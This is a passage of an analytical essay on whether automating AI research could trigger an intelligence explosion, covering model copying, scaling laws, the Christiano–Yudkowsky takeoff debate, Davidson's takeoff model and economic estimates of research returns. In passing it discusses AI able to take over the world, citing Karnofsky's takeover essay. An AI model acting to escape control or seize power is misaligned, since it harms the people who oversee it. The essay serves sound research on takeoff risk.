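Physical skill is the most obvious remaining gap, but the least important one for automating AI research. Noahpinion observes that few people expected AI to reach mathematicians before truck drivers. A machine that can't drive or repair a pump isn't a complete substitute for people, but AI researchers do nearly all their work on computers. Machines could therefore take over AI research without physical skills, though the need to build chip factories and data centres would affect how fast the research could then go.

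Learning from few examples matters more, and the evidence on it is mixed. Astra learned unfamiliar games from fewer moves than people needed, but only after training on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde instead trained a small network from scratch on about a thousand puzzles from the first ARC test, using one graphics card for an hour and a half. It solved 44% of that test's public evaluation puzzles and 7% of those in the harder second version. He calls learning from few examples the most important problem in AI.

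The comparison is somewhat unfair to the network, because people come to the puzzles with years of experience of the world. A laboratory also doesn't need to care how much text a model was trained on in the past if it now learns fast enough. Needing many examples to learn would be the greatest handicap in research on the largest training runs. Small experiments are cheap and plentiful, but a laboratory can afford only a few full-scale runs, so a researcher has to learn what works at that scale from a handful of cases.

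Reliability is easier to measure. *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates* describes a model that led several benchmarks in 2026 but had trouble telling what it knew from what it didn't. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% on a test of computer use whose tasks take it roughly 40 minutes each. Errors add up over a long project. If a system gets each step right 98% of the time, it completes twenty steps without an error only 67% of the time. If a check catches nine errors in ten and the system corrects them, the figure rises to 96%.

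AI research has more such checks than most work. Researchers can run code to see whether it crashes, and they can measure whether a training method lowers the error on new data. These tests cannot show whether an experiment was worth running, or whether a surprising result came from a bug that improved the score. Unreliable systems can therefore do a great deal of AI research if people supervise them and catch the mistakes that the tests miss.

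The most serious gap is probably that models don't learn on the job. They can take in a lot of material at once, and Hendrycks and colleagues say that users rely on this to make up for the missing memory, but that it is expensive and breaks down on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. Research projects often take months. After a year on one, a human researcher knows which ideas failed, which results to distrust and what a colleague meant by an ambiguous note, and has written down only part of it.

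Engineers can work around this without building a machine that learns as people do. A system can keep its own notes, as Astra did during the games, and a laboratory can train its next model on the records of everything the last one tried. Astra's two scores suggest that good ways of keeping earlier work can make a very large difference, although a game is far shorter than a research project. If these methods are good enough for months of work, machines could take over AI research while still failing the memory test that keeps them below the human level.

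## 2018 to 2024: how deep learning changed the case for and against an explosion

Hanson and Chollet were prepared to grant human-level AI, but the success of deep learning still affects their arguments about an explosion. A network that disproves a conjecture doesn't show whether the next improvement in AI will be harder to find than the last. However, the older debate left open what sort of machine would reach the human level, which matters for what happens afterwards, and the most likely candidate is now a large trained network. Copying one costs almost nothing, which strengthens the case for an explosion, but making a better one takes enormous amounts of computing power, which weakens it.

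### Copying a trained model

Bowden saw no point in a machine only as clever as a person. The best reply today is that people would run many such machines. A person takes over twenty years to train and can then do only one person's work, whereas a trained network is a file of numbers, called parameters, that a laboratory can copy at any time. Training also needs so much hardware that the laboratory already has enough to run a great many copies.

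Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. To produce a token, a network does about 2 operations for each parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Training on a token takes about 6 operations per parameter, because the training program also works backwards through the calculation to find how each parameter should change. So a laboratory that trained a model on 15 trillion tokens in 90 days could use the same hardware to generate 45 trillion tokens in the next 90, whatever the number of parameters, which cancels out. That is 5.8 million tokens a second, enough for about 580,000 copies of the model each writing 10 tokens a second.

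Ten tokens a second is slightly faster than the speed of human thought that Epoch AI assumed in its October 2025 estimate, *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*. But a model may need more tokens than a person to do the same work. Epoch AI reports that GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour. At that rate, the 580,000 copies would do as much work in an hour as 21,000 to 208,000 people, and they could work around the clock.

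Chips usually work less efficiently when they generate text than when they train, particularly with long documents, where memory speed limits them, but the calculation also assumes equal efficiency. If chips reached 40% of their top speed in training and only 10% in use, the number of copies would fall to about 145,000. The copies also need computing power to read. Most importantly, the calculation doesn't show that any of the copies can do research.

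Other estimates are much higher. Holden Karnofsky's 2022 Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* supposes a human-level system that takes 10³⁰ operations to train and 10¹⁴ operations a second to run. The computing power that trained it could then run several hundred million copies for a year. This is about 2,000 times as much work as in the illustration above, because Karnofsky assumed a much higher ratio of training computation to running computation. Epoch AI itself estimated 7 million "digital workers" for the chips OpenAI was using to run its models in 2025, with a range from 400,000 to 300 million. It put the combined staff of the leading laboratories at around 10,000 and cautioned that the machines couldn't yet do everything those people do.

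Even the low estimates weaken Chollet's argument that designing AI takes a civilisation, because a laboratory could start with as many artificial researchers as a city has people. Hanson had already expected cheap copies, made from brain scans. Deep learning made it possible to estimate how many artificial researchers a laboratory could run from the computing power used to train them.

It is hard to estimate what large numbers of human-level AI systems would achieve. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024) claimed that hundreds of millions of them could compress a decade of algorithmic progress into one year. He put the normal rate at about half an order of magnitude a year, so this would be a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency. But progress need not rise in proportion to the number of researchers. Identical copies may have the same ideas and miss the same mistakes. They also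 need the same hardware as their experiments. Shulman observed in an interview (*Carl Shulman on Dwarkesh podcast June 2023*) that software, unlike hardware, is free to copy. A laboratory can use its computing power either to run more copies or to train larger models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects millions of copies working 10 to 100 times faster than people, but adds that the physical world and other software may not respond as quickly (*The Adolescence of Technology*).

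### What more computing power buys

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Jared Kaplan and colleagues, measured how a model's errors in predicting the next token change with its size, its training data and the computing power used to train it. The errors fell smoothly as computing power increased, following a power law with a small exponent. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed that laboratories had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. Their model Chinchilla had a quarter as many parameters as an earlier DeepMind model and was trained on more than four times as much text. It performed better with about the same computing power.

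Some error always remains, because nobody can predict every word that someone else will write. For the rest, the reducible error, the relationship has the form

reducible error = *a* × *C*^(−*b*)

where *C* is computing power and *a* and *b* are constants. Kaplan's exponent for computing power was about 0.05. With *b* at that value, ten times the computing power leaves 10^(−0.05), or 89%, of the reducible error, a cut of about 11%.

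| Computing power | Reducible error left |
|---|---|
| 10 times as much | 89% |
| 100 times as much | 79% |
| 1,000 times as much | 71% |
| 1,000,000 times as much | 50% |

Hoffmann's results imply a larger exponent, around 0.15, which would halve the error for a hundredfold increase in compute. That is far better, but each halving still multiplies the cost by a hundred. If one halving takes a laboratory from a $1 million training run to a $100 million one, the next takes it to $10 billion and the one after that to $1 trillion. Vernor Vinge had similarly suggested in 1998 that the best software might improve only with the logarithm of hardware power.

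This is a serious problem for anyone who expects hardware alone to cause an explosion. It is weaker evidence against an explosion in general, because prediction error doesn't measure ability directly, and a small drop in error can come with a large gain in skill. For example, the last token of a long calculation may be one in a thousand, so getting it right hardly changes the average error, but the model may have to solve the whole problem to do it.

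The scaling laws also describe what more computing power achieves with a given method, but researchers keep finding better methods. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, a 2023 post by Tom Davidson, cites two estimates of how quickly image-recognition programs became more efficient. The computing power needed for the same result halved every 16 months in one estimate and every 10 months in the other. If AI systems doing research could find such improvements faster and faster, they could offset the rising cost of scale, but the scaling laws don't show whether this is possible.

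Since 2022, companies have trained small models on far more text than Hoffmann's team recommended, because small models are cheaper to run. Since 2024 they have also used reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and learns from the results, and have let models reason at length before answering. The scaling laws of 2020 and 2022 cover neither technique. But when OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model in 2024, its published results showed the same awkward pattern, with accuracy rising by roughly equal amounts each time computing power was multiplied by a given factor.

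### From one program to a whole laboratory

Yudkowsky and others had pictured an AI system that reads and rewrites its own source code. Deep learning makes this a poor description of how a system would improve. The program that trains a network is fairly short, and most of what the network can do depends on billions of parameters that nobody knows how to edit by hand. To build a better network, researchers change the data, the size or the training method and then train again, which takes weeks or months on thousands of chips for the largest models. This puts a long delay between improvements, like a long delay between generations of neutrons in Yudkowsky's comparison with a reactor.

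But AI can start to help with this work long before it could redesign itself. It can write the code for an experiment, or make the chips run a little faster. *When AI starts writing itself*, a 2025 article in Transformer, describes a Google DeepMind agent for improving algorithms, including those used to train the models it runs on. In 2024, Google said that AI was generating over 25% of its new code. This kind of automation spreads through a laboratory gradually, with people doing whatever the machines can't, so self-improvement may not begin on any particular day.

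This weakens Walsh's objection that the human level isn't a special point, since this route doesn't require anything special to happen at that level. It also supports Chollet's claim about bottlenecks, because a laboratory that has automated nearly everything may still have to wait for people to do the rest.

### Christiano's case for a gradual takeoff

In this debate, a "takeoff" is the rise from AI with modest effects to AI that transforms the world. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson was succeeded as the leading gradualist by Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who published the essay *Takeoff Speeds* in 2018. Yudkowsky replied to the essay passage by passage and then debated it with Christiano (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021).

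Christiano predicted that the world economy would double over a full four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, several times faster than today. This scenario came to be called "slow" takeoff, but it would still be extremely fast by historical standards, and it would change the world sooner, before anyone had built a vastly superhuman machine.

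His main argument was that slightly worse AI would come before AI able to take over the world. If a company could spend some sum on a system that could take over the world, then six months earlier somebody would almost certainly have found it worth spending half as much on one that could merely transform it. With many competitors looking for these opportunities, no project would jump from useless to overwhelmingly powerful. Deep learning fits this argument fairly well, since models tend to improve steadily as laboratories make them larger.

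Our own species is the obvious counterexample. Human brains aren't very different from those of chimpanzees, but humans have built spaceships and chimpanzees have built nothing close. Christiano replied that evolution wasn't selecting for skill at technology. An ability that isn't being optimised can change suddenly, whereas AI companies work directly on usefulness and will take each gain as soon as they can.

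Christiano expected acceleration and did not doubt the explosion itself. In the debate he described AI doubling the speed of AI research, then doubling it again perhaps six months later, and again three months after that. Yudkowsky's old sketch had the same shrinking intervals. Christiano disagreed about how fast progress would be when machines first contributed as much as people. He thought AI would then need about a year to become twice as useful, which would give the world time to notice, whereas a doubling within days would not.

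### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky accepted that every technology has precursors but denied that a precursor with most of the technology has a proportionate share of the effect. He asked for an example of a cryptocurrency that had 95% of Bitcoin's ideas a year earlier and handled 10% as many transactions. He also thought Christiano had dismissed the comparison with chimpanzees too easily. Even if evolution was not selecting for general intelligence, he argued, a fairly small change to an ape's brain produced it, so such changes exist and AI researchers might come across one too.

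This shows that a jump is possible but gives little indication of how likely one is. Christiano needed a reason to expect smooth progress, and competition was one. Yudkowsky's examples suggest that this reason is not conclusive, particularly since a single laboratory can be well ahead of the rest, as DeepMind was with its protein-folding program AlphaFold 2.

Yudkowsky's reply about self-improvement is less convincing. Christiano had argued that AI which is mediocre at improving itself would come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky objected that feedback loops aren't so smooth, because a reactor in which each neutron produces 0.999 new ones behaves very differently from one in which each produces 1.001. But the difference becomes dramatic only after many generations. Starting from a million neutrons, the first reactor has about 905,000 after 100 generations and the second about 1,105,000.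 After 10,000 generations, the first has about 45 and the second about 22 billion. Those 10,000 generations take 17 minutes if each lasts a tenth of a second, but over 800 years if each lasts a month because a new model has to be trained.

So in AI research, a loop that barely crosses the threshold would start slowly. The system might then raise its own multiplication factor by getting better at research, which neutrons can't do. The speed of this would depend on how much each improvement helped with the next, which neither man had measured.

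Yudkowsky had a stronger argument about the economy. He expected regulations and slow institutions to keep AI from doubling world output until it was powerful enough to ignore them. He noted that designing a vaccine already takes only about a day and that most of the delay comes afterwards. If he was right, the warning Christiano expected might never appear in economic statistics. A laboratory doesn't need anyone's permission to use AI in its own experiments, so research could speed up while the rest of the economy changed little.

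Events since then don't settle the argument. Christiano predicted that coding assistants would start out poor, improve in small steps, and eventually speed up programming a great deal. They have become much more useful over several years. He also expected AI to pass slowly through the human range on many tasks, but scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose sharply within six months of the test's release. A sudden rise on one test is compatible with gradual progress overall, though it should make gradualists less confident that any particular skill will improve gradually.

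### Davidson's model

Davidson worked at the foundation Open Philanthropy when he tried to put numbers on the dispute. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of the world's cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. "Readily" means profitably and with less than a year's work to adapt. He treated AI progress as growth in "effective compute":

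effective compute = quality of algorithms × computing power per dollar × dollars spent

Doubling the efficiency of algorithms increases effective compute as much as doubling the number of chips. Davidson guessed that the final system would need 10³⁶ operations with the algorithms of 2020, and that AI able to do 20% of tasks would need 10³². Effective compute would have to grow 10,000-fold to cross this gap, though he thought any gap from tenfold to a hundred-million-fold was plausible.

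He then estimated how fast research would close the gap. On his reading of past data, each doubling of cumulative spending on chip research doubled computing power per dollar about five times. He put the figure for algorithms at about 1.25 doublings but called that estimate shaky, and economists have since tried to measure it more carefully.

Automation speeds this up before AI can do every task. If AI takes over half the tasks in a field, people can concentrate on the other half, which at least doubles the field's output. In Davidson's model, unlimited AI labour on the automated half might raise output eightfold, with the tasks left to people limiting the increase. At 75% automation, the increase ranges from fourfold to 64-fold. The same applies to AI research, so the gap closes faster as AI crosses more of it.

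| Calculation | Years from 20% to 100% |
|---|---|
| Simple estimate without automation | 8 |
| Full model with automation, best-guess inputs | 5 |
| Full model, median over many sets of inputs | 3 |

Varying the inputs at random gave a gap with a tenth percentile of 0.8 years and a ninetieth of 12.5. The median is lower than the best guess partly because the gap can't be larger than the distance to human-level AI, so low estimates of that distance rule out large gaps. Davidson also allowed for the possibility that AI research is easier to automate than other work. When he measured the time between automating 20% and 100% of tasks in AI research and chip design, instead of in the whole economy, the median was 4.3 years.

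These results undermine the assumption that a continuous takeoff must be slow. Davidson gave about a 15% chance that takeoff would last less than a year, even without a sudden jump. Christiano may therefore have been right that takeoff would be continuous but too confident about how long it would last.

The results depend heavily on the size of the gap, and the evidence for its size is thin. One of Davidson's arguments starts from data suggesting that people with 10% larger brains score about 5 IQ points higher. "Extrapolating heroically", as he says, a brain ten times larger would gain about 120 points, which implies a gap of a hundredfold or less. This extends a small correlation a very long way, and he recognised that AI might be good at some tasks and hopeless at others, which would make the gap much larger. He also left out data as an input and ignored delays in deploying new systems.

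The median date for human-level AI in Davidson's model was 2043. If progress since 2023 means that human-level AI needs less computing power than he assumed, the takeoff in his model becomes faster as well as earlier. He found that takeoff was significantly faster with a requirement of about 10³¹ operations instead of 10³⁶.

Davidson's report is mostly about the approach to human-level AI, but he also guessed that vastly superhuman AI would follow in less than a year, chiefly because the machines would multiply research effort on algorithms more than tenfold. Objections to an explosion concern this later period. A sceptic can accept the tenfold increase in effort and still question how much more progress it would produce.

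### Should past errors count against today's doubters?

People who said that machines would never use language sensibly or discover anything were wrong, and many who expected it to take far longer were wrong too. That does not mean that people who now doubt an explosion will also be wrong.

Earlier sceptics often mistook an obstacle to one method for an obstacle to all methods. Lighthill did this with search, and Allen and Greaves did it with the need for a theory of human cognition, but deep learning largely got around both problems. Someone who says today that a shortage of chips or data must stop an explosion may be making the same mistake, especially if they haven't measured how much the shortage matters. Yudkowsky complained in 2021 that people who had found Hanson persuasive in 2008 were caught off guard by AlphaGo, GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2.

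In 2025 Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, which makes training data for automating software work, told Transformer that AI was "very far" from doing fairly simple software tasks by itself, and that automating AI research would be vastly harder. In June 2026 Anthropic praised its models' skill at running experiments. It has an interest in doing so, but even a much weaker result would be hard to reconcile with Erdil's claim about simple software tasks, though he could still be right that automating AI research is vastly harder.

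The case against using the track record is stronger. Many doubters of an explosion, including More and Hanson, never made the failed predictions. Sceptics who said "not for decades" in the 1960s and 1970s were right, but it's easy to forget correct predictions that nothing will happen. Many believers have also been wrong, including Good, who misjudged the date of an ultraintelligent machine, so past errors would disqualify them as well.

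The two sides also disagree about whose predictions have held up better. In their debate, Christiano said that predictions based on Yudkowsky's views had been much more wrong than right for 2015 to 2020. Yudkowsky thought he had been wrong in the other direction, because events had moved even further from Hanson's expectations than he had predicted. Both were judging the same five years, and neither could cite a case of machines taking over AI research, because none had occurred.

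Even a terrible record would only be a reason to ignore the doubters, not to believe the opposite. Suppose someone would give an explosion a 50% chance without hearing from any experts, but lowers this to 20% because several experts doubt it. If those experts turn out to have no special insight, the estimate should return to 50%. It should rise above that only if their doubts were a sign that an explosion was coming, and nobody has shown that they are.

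Claims that machines won't be able to do something have failed so often that we should be less confident in such claims about parts of AI research. That record has much less bearing on More's point that a faster mind still has to wait for its experiments. To answer him, someone has to find out how long the experiments take and how much researchers could learn from cheaper ones.

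## 2020 to 2026: whether returns to research are high enough for an explosion

Robin Hanson had no data for AI when he argued that improvements get harder because people make the easiest ones first. Economists have since measured the effect in other fields. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues divided the rate of progress in a field by the research effort behind it, and found that this ratio had fallen almost everywhere they looked. Their best-known case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Maintaining that pace took 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971.

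That sounds fatal to an explosion, but the same figures also support the opposite conclusion. Over those 43 years the number of transistors doubled about 21 times, while research effort doubled only about four times. Each doubling of effort therefore went with about five doublings of the result. Suppose that chips had done the research themselves, and that twice as many transistors had done twice as much of it. One doubling of transistors would have paid for the next several. Ideas became much harder to find, but not nearly fast enough to stop such a loop. (Chips don't design chips unaided, and each generation needs new factories, so this doesn't mean that a hardware explosion was ever close.)

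Diminishing returns alone therefore don't rule out an explosion. It depends on whether research gets harder faster than AI adds to the research effort.

### The condition for acceleration

Most of the recent models make this comparison with an equation that the economist Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors, introduced in 1995. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software, so that when *A* doubles, the same chips do twice as much work. Let *I* be the research input. Then

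growth rate of *A* = *θ* × *I*^*λ* ÷ *A*^*β*

where *θ* is a constant. The exponent *λ* is usually below 1, because researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If *λ* is 0.75, twice as many researchers make progress 1.68 times as fast. The exponent *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If *β* is 1, the same team grows *A* at only half the rate once *A* has doubled.

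Now suppose that AI does all the research and that the number of chips stays the same. When *A* doubles, those chips can run twice as many artificial researchers, so *I* rises in proportion to *A*. Putting *A* in place of *I* gives

growth rate of *A* ∝ *A*^*λ* ÷ *A*^*β* = *A*^(*λ* − *β*)

Growth speeds up as *A* rises only if *λ* is larger than *β*, or equivalently, if *r* = *λ*/*β* is above 1. Each doubling takes 2^(*β* − *λ*) times as long as the last.

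| *λ* | *β* | *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings if the first takes a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.84 times | 5.2 years |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 | the same | 10 years |
| 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.19 times | 24.6 years |

Ideas get harder to find in every row. Bloom's result shows that *β* is greater than zero, but an explosion fizzles only if *β* is greater than *λ*.

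People can also try to measure the ratio *r*. When research input and efficiency both grow steadily, *r* is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of input. The figure of about five for transistors is a rough estimate of *r* for chips.

The philosopher Toby Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that the model using *A* describes a "labour explosion", in which a laboratory gains more artificial researchers but none of them becomes cleverer. He considers it something like a lower bound, since the machines could also work on becoming cleverer.

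### When people keep some of the work

The derivation assumed that AI does all the research. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones had examined what happens when it doesn't. In their models, full automation of research can make growth explode even though ideas get harder to find. If people still do some tasks that research can't do without, progress ends up depending on those people.

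In the extreme case, research needs every task in fixed proportions. If people keep 10% of the tasks, everyone can concentrate on those, so research goes ten times faster, but adding more machines doesn't speed it up further. To raise the limit to twenty times, AI has to take over half of the remaining tasks.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects of better technology, which gives a laboratory more AI labour from the same chips and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. More labour can't substitute for a missing ability, since if one copy of a system can't choose a good research question, a million copies can't either. In this kind of model, growth keeps accelerating only if the human-only share of tasks keeps shrinking quickly enough.

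*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) treats this as a fairly minor problem. It cites a model by Davidson and others in which AI speeds up both software and hardware research, and fast enough automation sets off an explosion despite the tasks that remain. The model shows what could happen in principle. Whether people agree with the optimists or with Aghion's warning depends mainly on how quickly they expect the last few tasks to be automated, and the earlier evidence about research judgement suggests that those may be the hardest.

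### Thorstad's five reasons for doubt

Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) is the fullest philosophical attack on the growth claims. He grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may approach human intelligence, but disputes that their intelligence will then grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude beyond ours.

He first argues that sustained accelerating growth is rare, so anyone who predicts it needs strong evidence. As a caution, he cites a well-known 1960 calculation which projected that the world's population would become infinite in 2026. The population is actually about 8 billion. This example is a good reason not to extrapolate a curve just because it fits the past, but it doesn't show how strong the evidence about AI is.

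His second reason is that ideas get harder to find. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first, and argues that machines would face the same difficulty. Proponents of an intelligence explosion have no good answer to that, but they don't need one because, as Thorstad notes, several models that predict explosive growth already include diminishing returns. For the point to count as an objection, he would need evidence that *r* is below 1, and examples of falling research productivity don't provide it.

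His third reason, bottlenecks, was also one of Chollet's. The arithmetic is the same as for the tasks that people still do. The objection is serious wherever one step is hard to improve.

Fourth, physical limits will end the growth. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars. These limits matter much more for hardware than for a loop that improves software on the chips a laboratory already has. Software must have limits too, but they can't have been very close in 2019, because by 2026 the computing power needed to train a model to GPT-2's level had fallen by a factor of 700, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

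Thorstad's last reason is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the quantities engineers improve. Transistor counts rose about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration, in which exponential increases in computing power brought at best linear gains in performance.

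The chess figures are weaker evidence than they look. On the Elo scale used to rate chess players, a lead of 400 points means odds of about 10 to 1. As Ord observes, the scale is logarithmic, so a program whose rating rises in a straight line is also improving exponentially when measured by its odds of beating a fixed opponent. Neither description is obviously right. The condition *r* > 1 avoids this problem by measuring how much research the machines can do, which can be counted in equally clever researchers. But someone who relies on this reply gives up the claim that each machine becomes vastly more intelligent, which Thorstad set out to attack.

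### His criticism of Chalmers and Bostrom

Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis by comparing Turing with an average person. Thorstad objects that this evidence comes from the very start of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas. The comparison also treats intelligence and design skill as the same thing. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer, and it isn't clear that the machines he designed could design anything.

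Bostrom gave several reasons to expect low recalcitrance, his term for the difficulty of improving a system. Thorstad accepts that engineers could speed up the first brain emulations, feed a system more data or buy better hardware, but sees no reason to think that any of these would be enough for an explosion. A system could read the whole Library of Congress, for example, but people have long had access to the same books. He thinks two other suggestions, that AI might need only one more insight or might suddenly improve when general reasoning takes over, restate the hope without supporting it. These criticisms are mostly fair, because Bostrom described ways an explosion could start but gave little evidence about how long it would last.

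Thorstad is less convincing when he answers Bostrom's appeal to Moore's law. He argues that recalcitrance must have been rising because effort rose 18-fold. But Bostrom defines recalcitrance as effort divided by the *amount* of improvement per year, whereas Bloom and his colleagues measured *percentage* improvement. By 2014 chips were gaining about 3 million times as many transistors per year as in 1971, for 18 times the effort, so recalcitrance on Bostrom's definition had fallen by a factor of about 165,000. The rise in effort therefore hardly damages the hardware part of Bostrom's argument. Thorstad's separate point that more transistors don't bring proportionally more intelligence is a stronger objection to it.

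*What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* replies to this and similar criticism from philosophers. It concedes that the most extreme takeoffs are highly improbable, but argues that self-improvement could credibly change AI capabilities enough, in a short time, to matter for safety. Thorstad could accept much of this. A burst of progress that makes AI software thirty times more efficient in a year and then stops would be alarming, but it wouldn't carry intelligence several orders of magnitude beyond the human level. The two sides disagree less about how much growth to expect than about how much would count as an intelligence explosion.

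### Estimates from past software

In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) tried to measure *r* for several kinds of software. The simplest method is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research input. When they had enough data, they instead fitted Jones's equation to a series of measurements, allowing for random fluctuations and sudden jumps. Stockfish, a free chess program, made such a jump in 2020 when its developers added a neural network.

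The last column of the table below converts their results into the length of each doubling, assuming *λ* is 0.75. The chess figure is a single estimate, and the others are 90% intervals.

| Field | *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.825 | 1.12 times |
| Computer vision | 0.821 to 2.420 | 1.12 to 0.74 times |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.459 to 3.673 | 1.85 to 0.69 times |
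| SAT solvers (programs for logic puzzles) | 1.279 to 6.897 | 0.89 to 0.64 times |
| Linear programming | 0.245 to 3.095 | 4.96 to 0.70 times |

Only the interval for SAT solvers lies entirely above 1. The other three are compatible with either acceleration or a slowdown, and the one for linear programming ranges from a process that almost stops after a few doublings to one that accelerates rapidly.

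More data would narrow these ranges, but researchers also have to decide what counts as research input. For chess, it could be the people who work on the best chess programs or everyone who works on game-playing programs. The narrower group probably grew faster because it started smaller, and faster growth in input means a lower *r*. If researchers also had more computers to test their ideas on every year, some of the progress came from the computers, and counting only people makes the estimate of *r* too high. The data must also be very weak, because Erdil and colleagues report that they often couldn't rule out *λ* = 0, which would implausibly mean that research effort had no effect.

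Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used these estimates in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) and concluded that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* interprets the evidence similarly, but warns that it rests on limited data and stylised models. Judging by the table, I think "could" is right and "probably will" would be too strong.

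Only the simple method is available for language models. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year and that research input also triples, which gives an *r* of exactly 1. They also list other estimates of algorithmic progress, from 1.5 times a year for small models to 10 times a year when improvements at every stage of development are counted. With the same growth in input, these would give an *r* between 0.37 and 2.1. Some of this spread exists because the estimates cover different things, but whether the method predicts a slowdown or an explosion depends on which estimate of past progress is used.

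### Whether thinking can replace computing power

All of this treats research as only thinking, but AI researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs. Most of the rest went into experiments.

Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) used data on four leading laboratories from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how well researchers and computing power can replace each other. It measured this by the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, which is the percentage by which a laboratory raises its ratio of computing power to researchers when computing power becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages. If *σ* is well above 1, more researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. If it is near 0, research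 needs both in fixed proportions, and a million extra researchers would achieve almost nothing without more chips.

Computing power became far cheaper over this period, and laboratories bought far more of it per researcher. In the baseline model, which counts all research computing power alike, this makes computing power and researchers strong substitutes. In the other model, an experiment at the scale of the best current models needs more computing power every year. If a laboratory has a hundred times as much computing power but its largest training run is also a hundred times larger, it can still run only the same number of full-scale experiments. Counted this way, the number of experiments per researcher barely changed, and the estimate of *σ* is about 0.

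The same data therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on whether useful experiments have to grow with the largest models. Whitfill and Wu don't claim to know which is right, and they say their measures of wages and computing power are limited.

In an intermediate case, suppose that *σ* is exactly 1 and that thinking accounts for a third of the cost of research, roughly the share that a 2024 estimate gave to researchers' salaries. If efficiency doubles and only the thinking doubles with it, total research input rises by a factor of 2^(1/3), or 1.26. Acceleration then requires *r* > 3 instead of *r* > 1, and most of the estimates in the table do not meet that condition. But better algorithms may also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If every doubling of efficiency lets the laboratory run twice as many useful experiments on the same chips, the condition returns to *r* > 1.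 So the argument again depends on whether small experiments are sufficient.

A 2025 study by Hans Gundlach and others, which Cunningham and colleagues discuss at length, provides evidence against an intelligence explosion. It found that algorithms had improved faster for large models than for small ones, so some improvements may only show up in large training runs. In the extreme case, a laboratory could not benefit from better algorithms until it had enough chips to use them. However, researchers may have found algorithms that suit large models because they expected to train large models. If chips became scarce, they would have a reason to look for algorithms that work well on the chips they have, though nobody knows how many there are to find.

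A laboratory can also spend the money its AI earns on more chips, which it can use to improve the AI. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in their fullest model. The world's stock of AI chips has been growing by a factor of about 3.3 a year. If software progress can't accelerate by itself, this wider loop might still accelerate, but only as fast as people can finance and build factories and power stations.

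### Data as a second bottleneck

Data can also run short, because people don't write more text when laboratories get better chips. Under the training recipe that Hoffmann's team recommended in 2022, a model trained with a hundred times as much computing power needs about ten times as much text. A model can generate its own text, but it can't find out that way whether a drug works or what a customer wanted.

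How serious this is depends partly on what "algorithmic progress" has been. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues that most of it has been progress in data, such as filtering out bad text and collecting better examples. If he is right, an artificial researcher who is brilliant at mathematics may not help much, and past estimates of *r* attribute to researchers progress that came partly from buying data. A 2024 study by Anson Ho and others suggests the opposite. It found that most algorithmic improvements let a model learn more from the same text. If so, better algorithms relieve the shortage.

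Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between kinds of data. Filtering the text used in early training seems to be a one-time gain for a laboratory. Practice problems for reinforcement learning are easier to produce in quantity, and AI systems could help design them. This works best where a computer can check the answer, as with code and much of mathematics. A computer can also check much of AI research, but not the choice of which project deserves a year of work. A shortage of data is therefore more likely to make AI's abilities uneven than to stop progress everywhere.

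### How long each cycle takes

With *r* at 1.5, each doubling takes 0.84 times as long as the last, and infinitely many doublings would fit into 6.3 years. Everyone agrees that something would interfere before then. Ord argues that it may be the time each pass around the loop takes, which he calls the generation time.

The equations treat improvement as continuous, as if every small gain immediately helped to produce the next. But a laboratory has to design a model, train it and put it to work before it gets any benefit. Suppose capability starts at 1 and grows by its own square in each three-month cycle. It rises to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806, then passes 3 million in the fifth cycle. The corresponding continuous equation reaches infinity after three months, while the stepwise version stays finite because only finitely many cycles fit into any period and each adds a finite amount.

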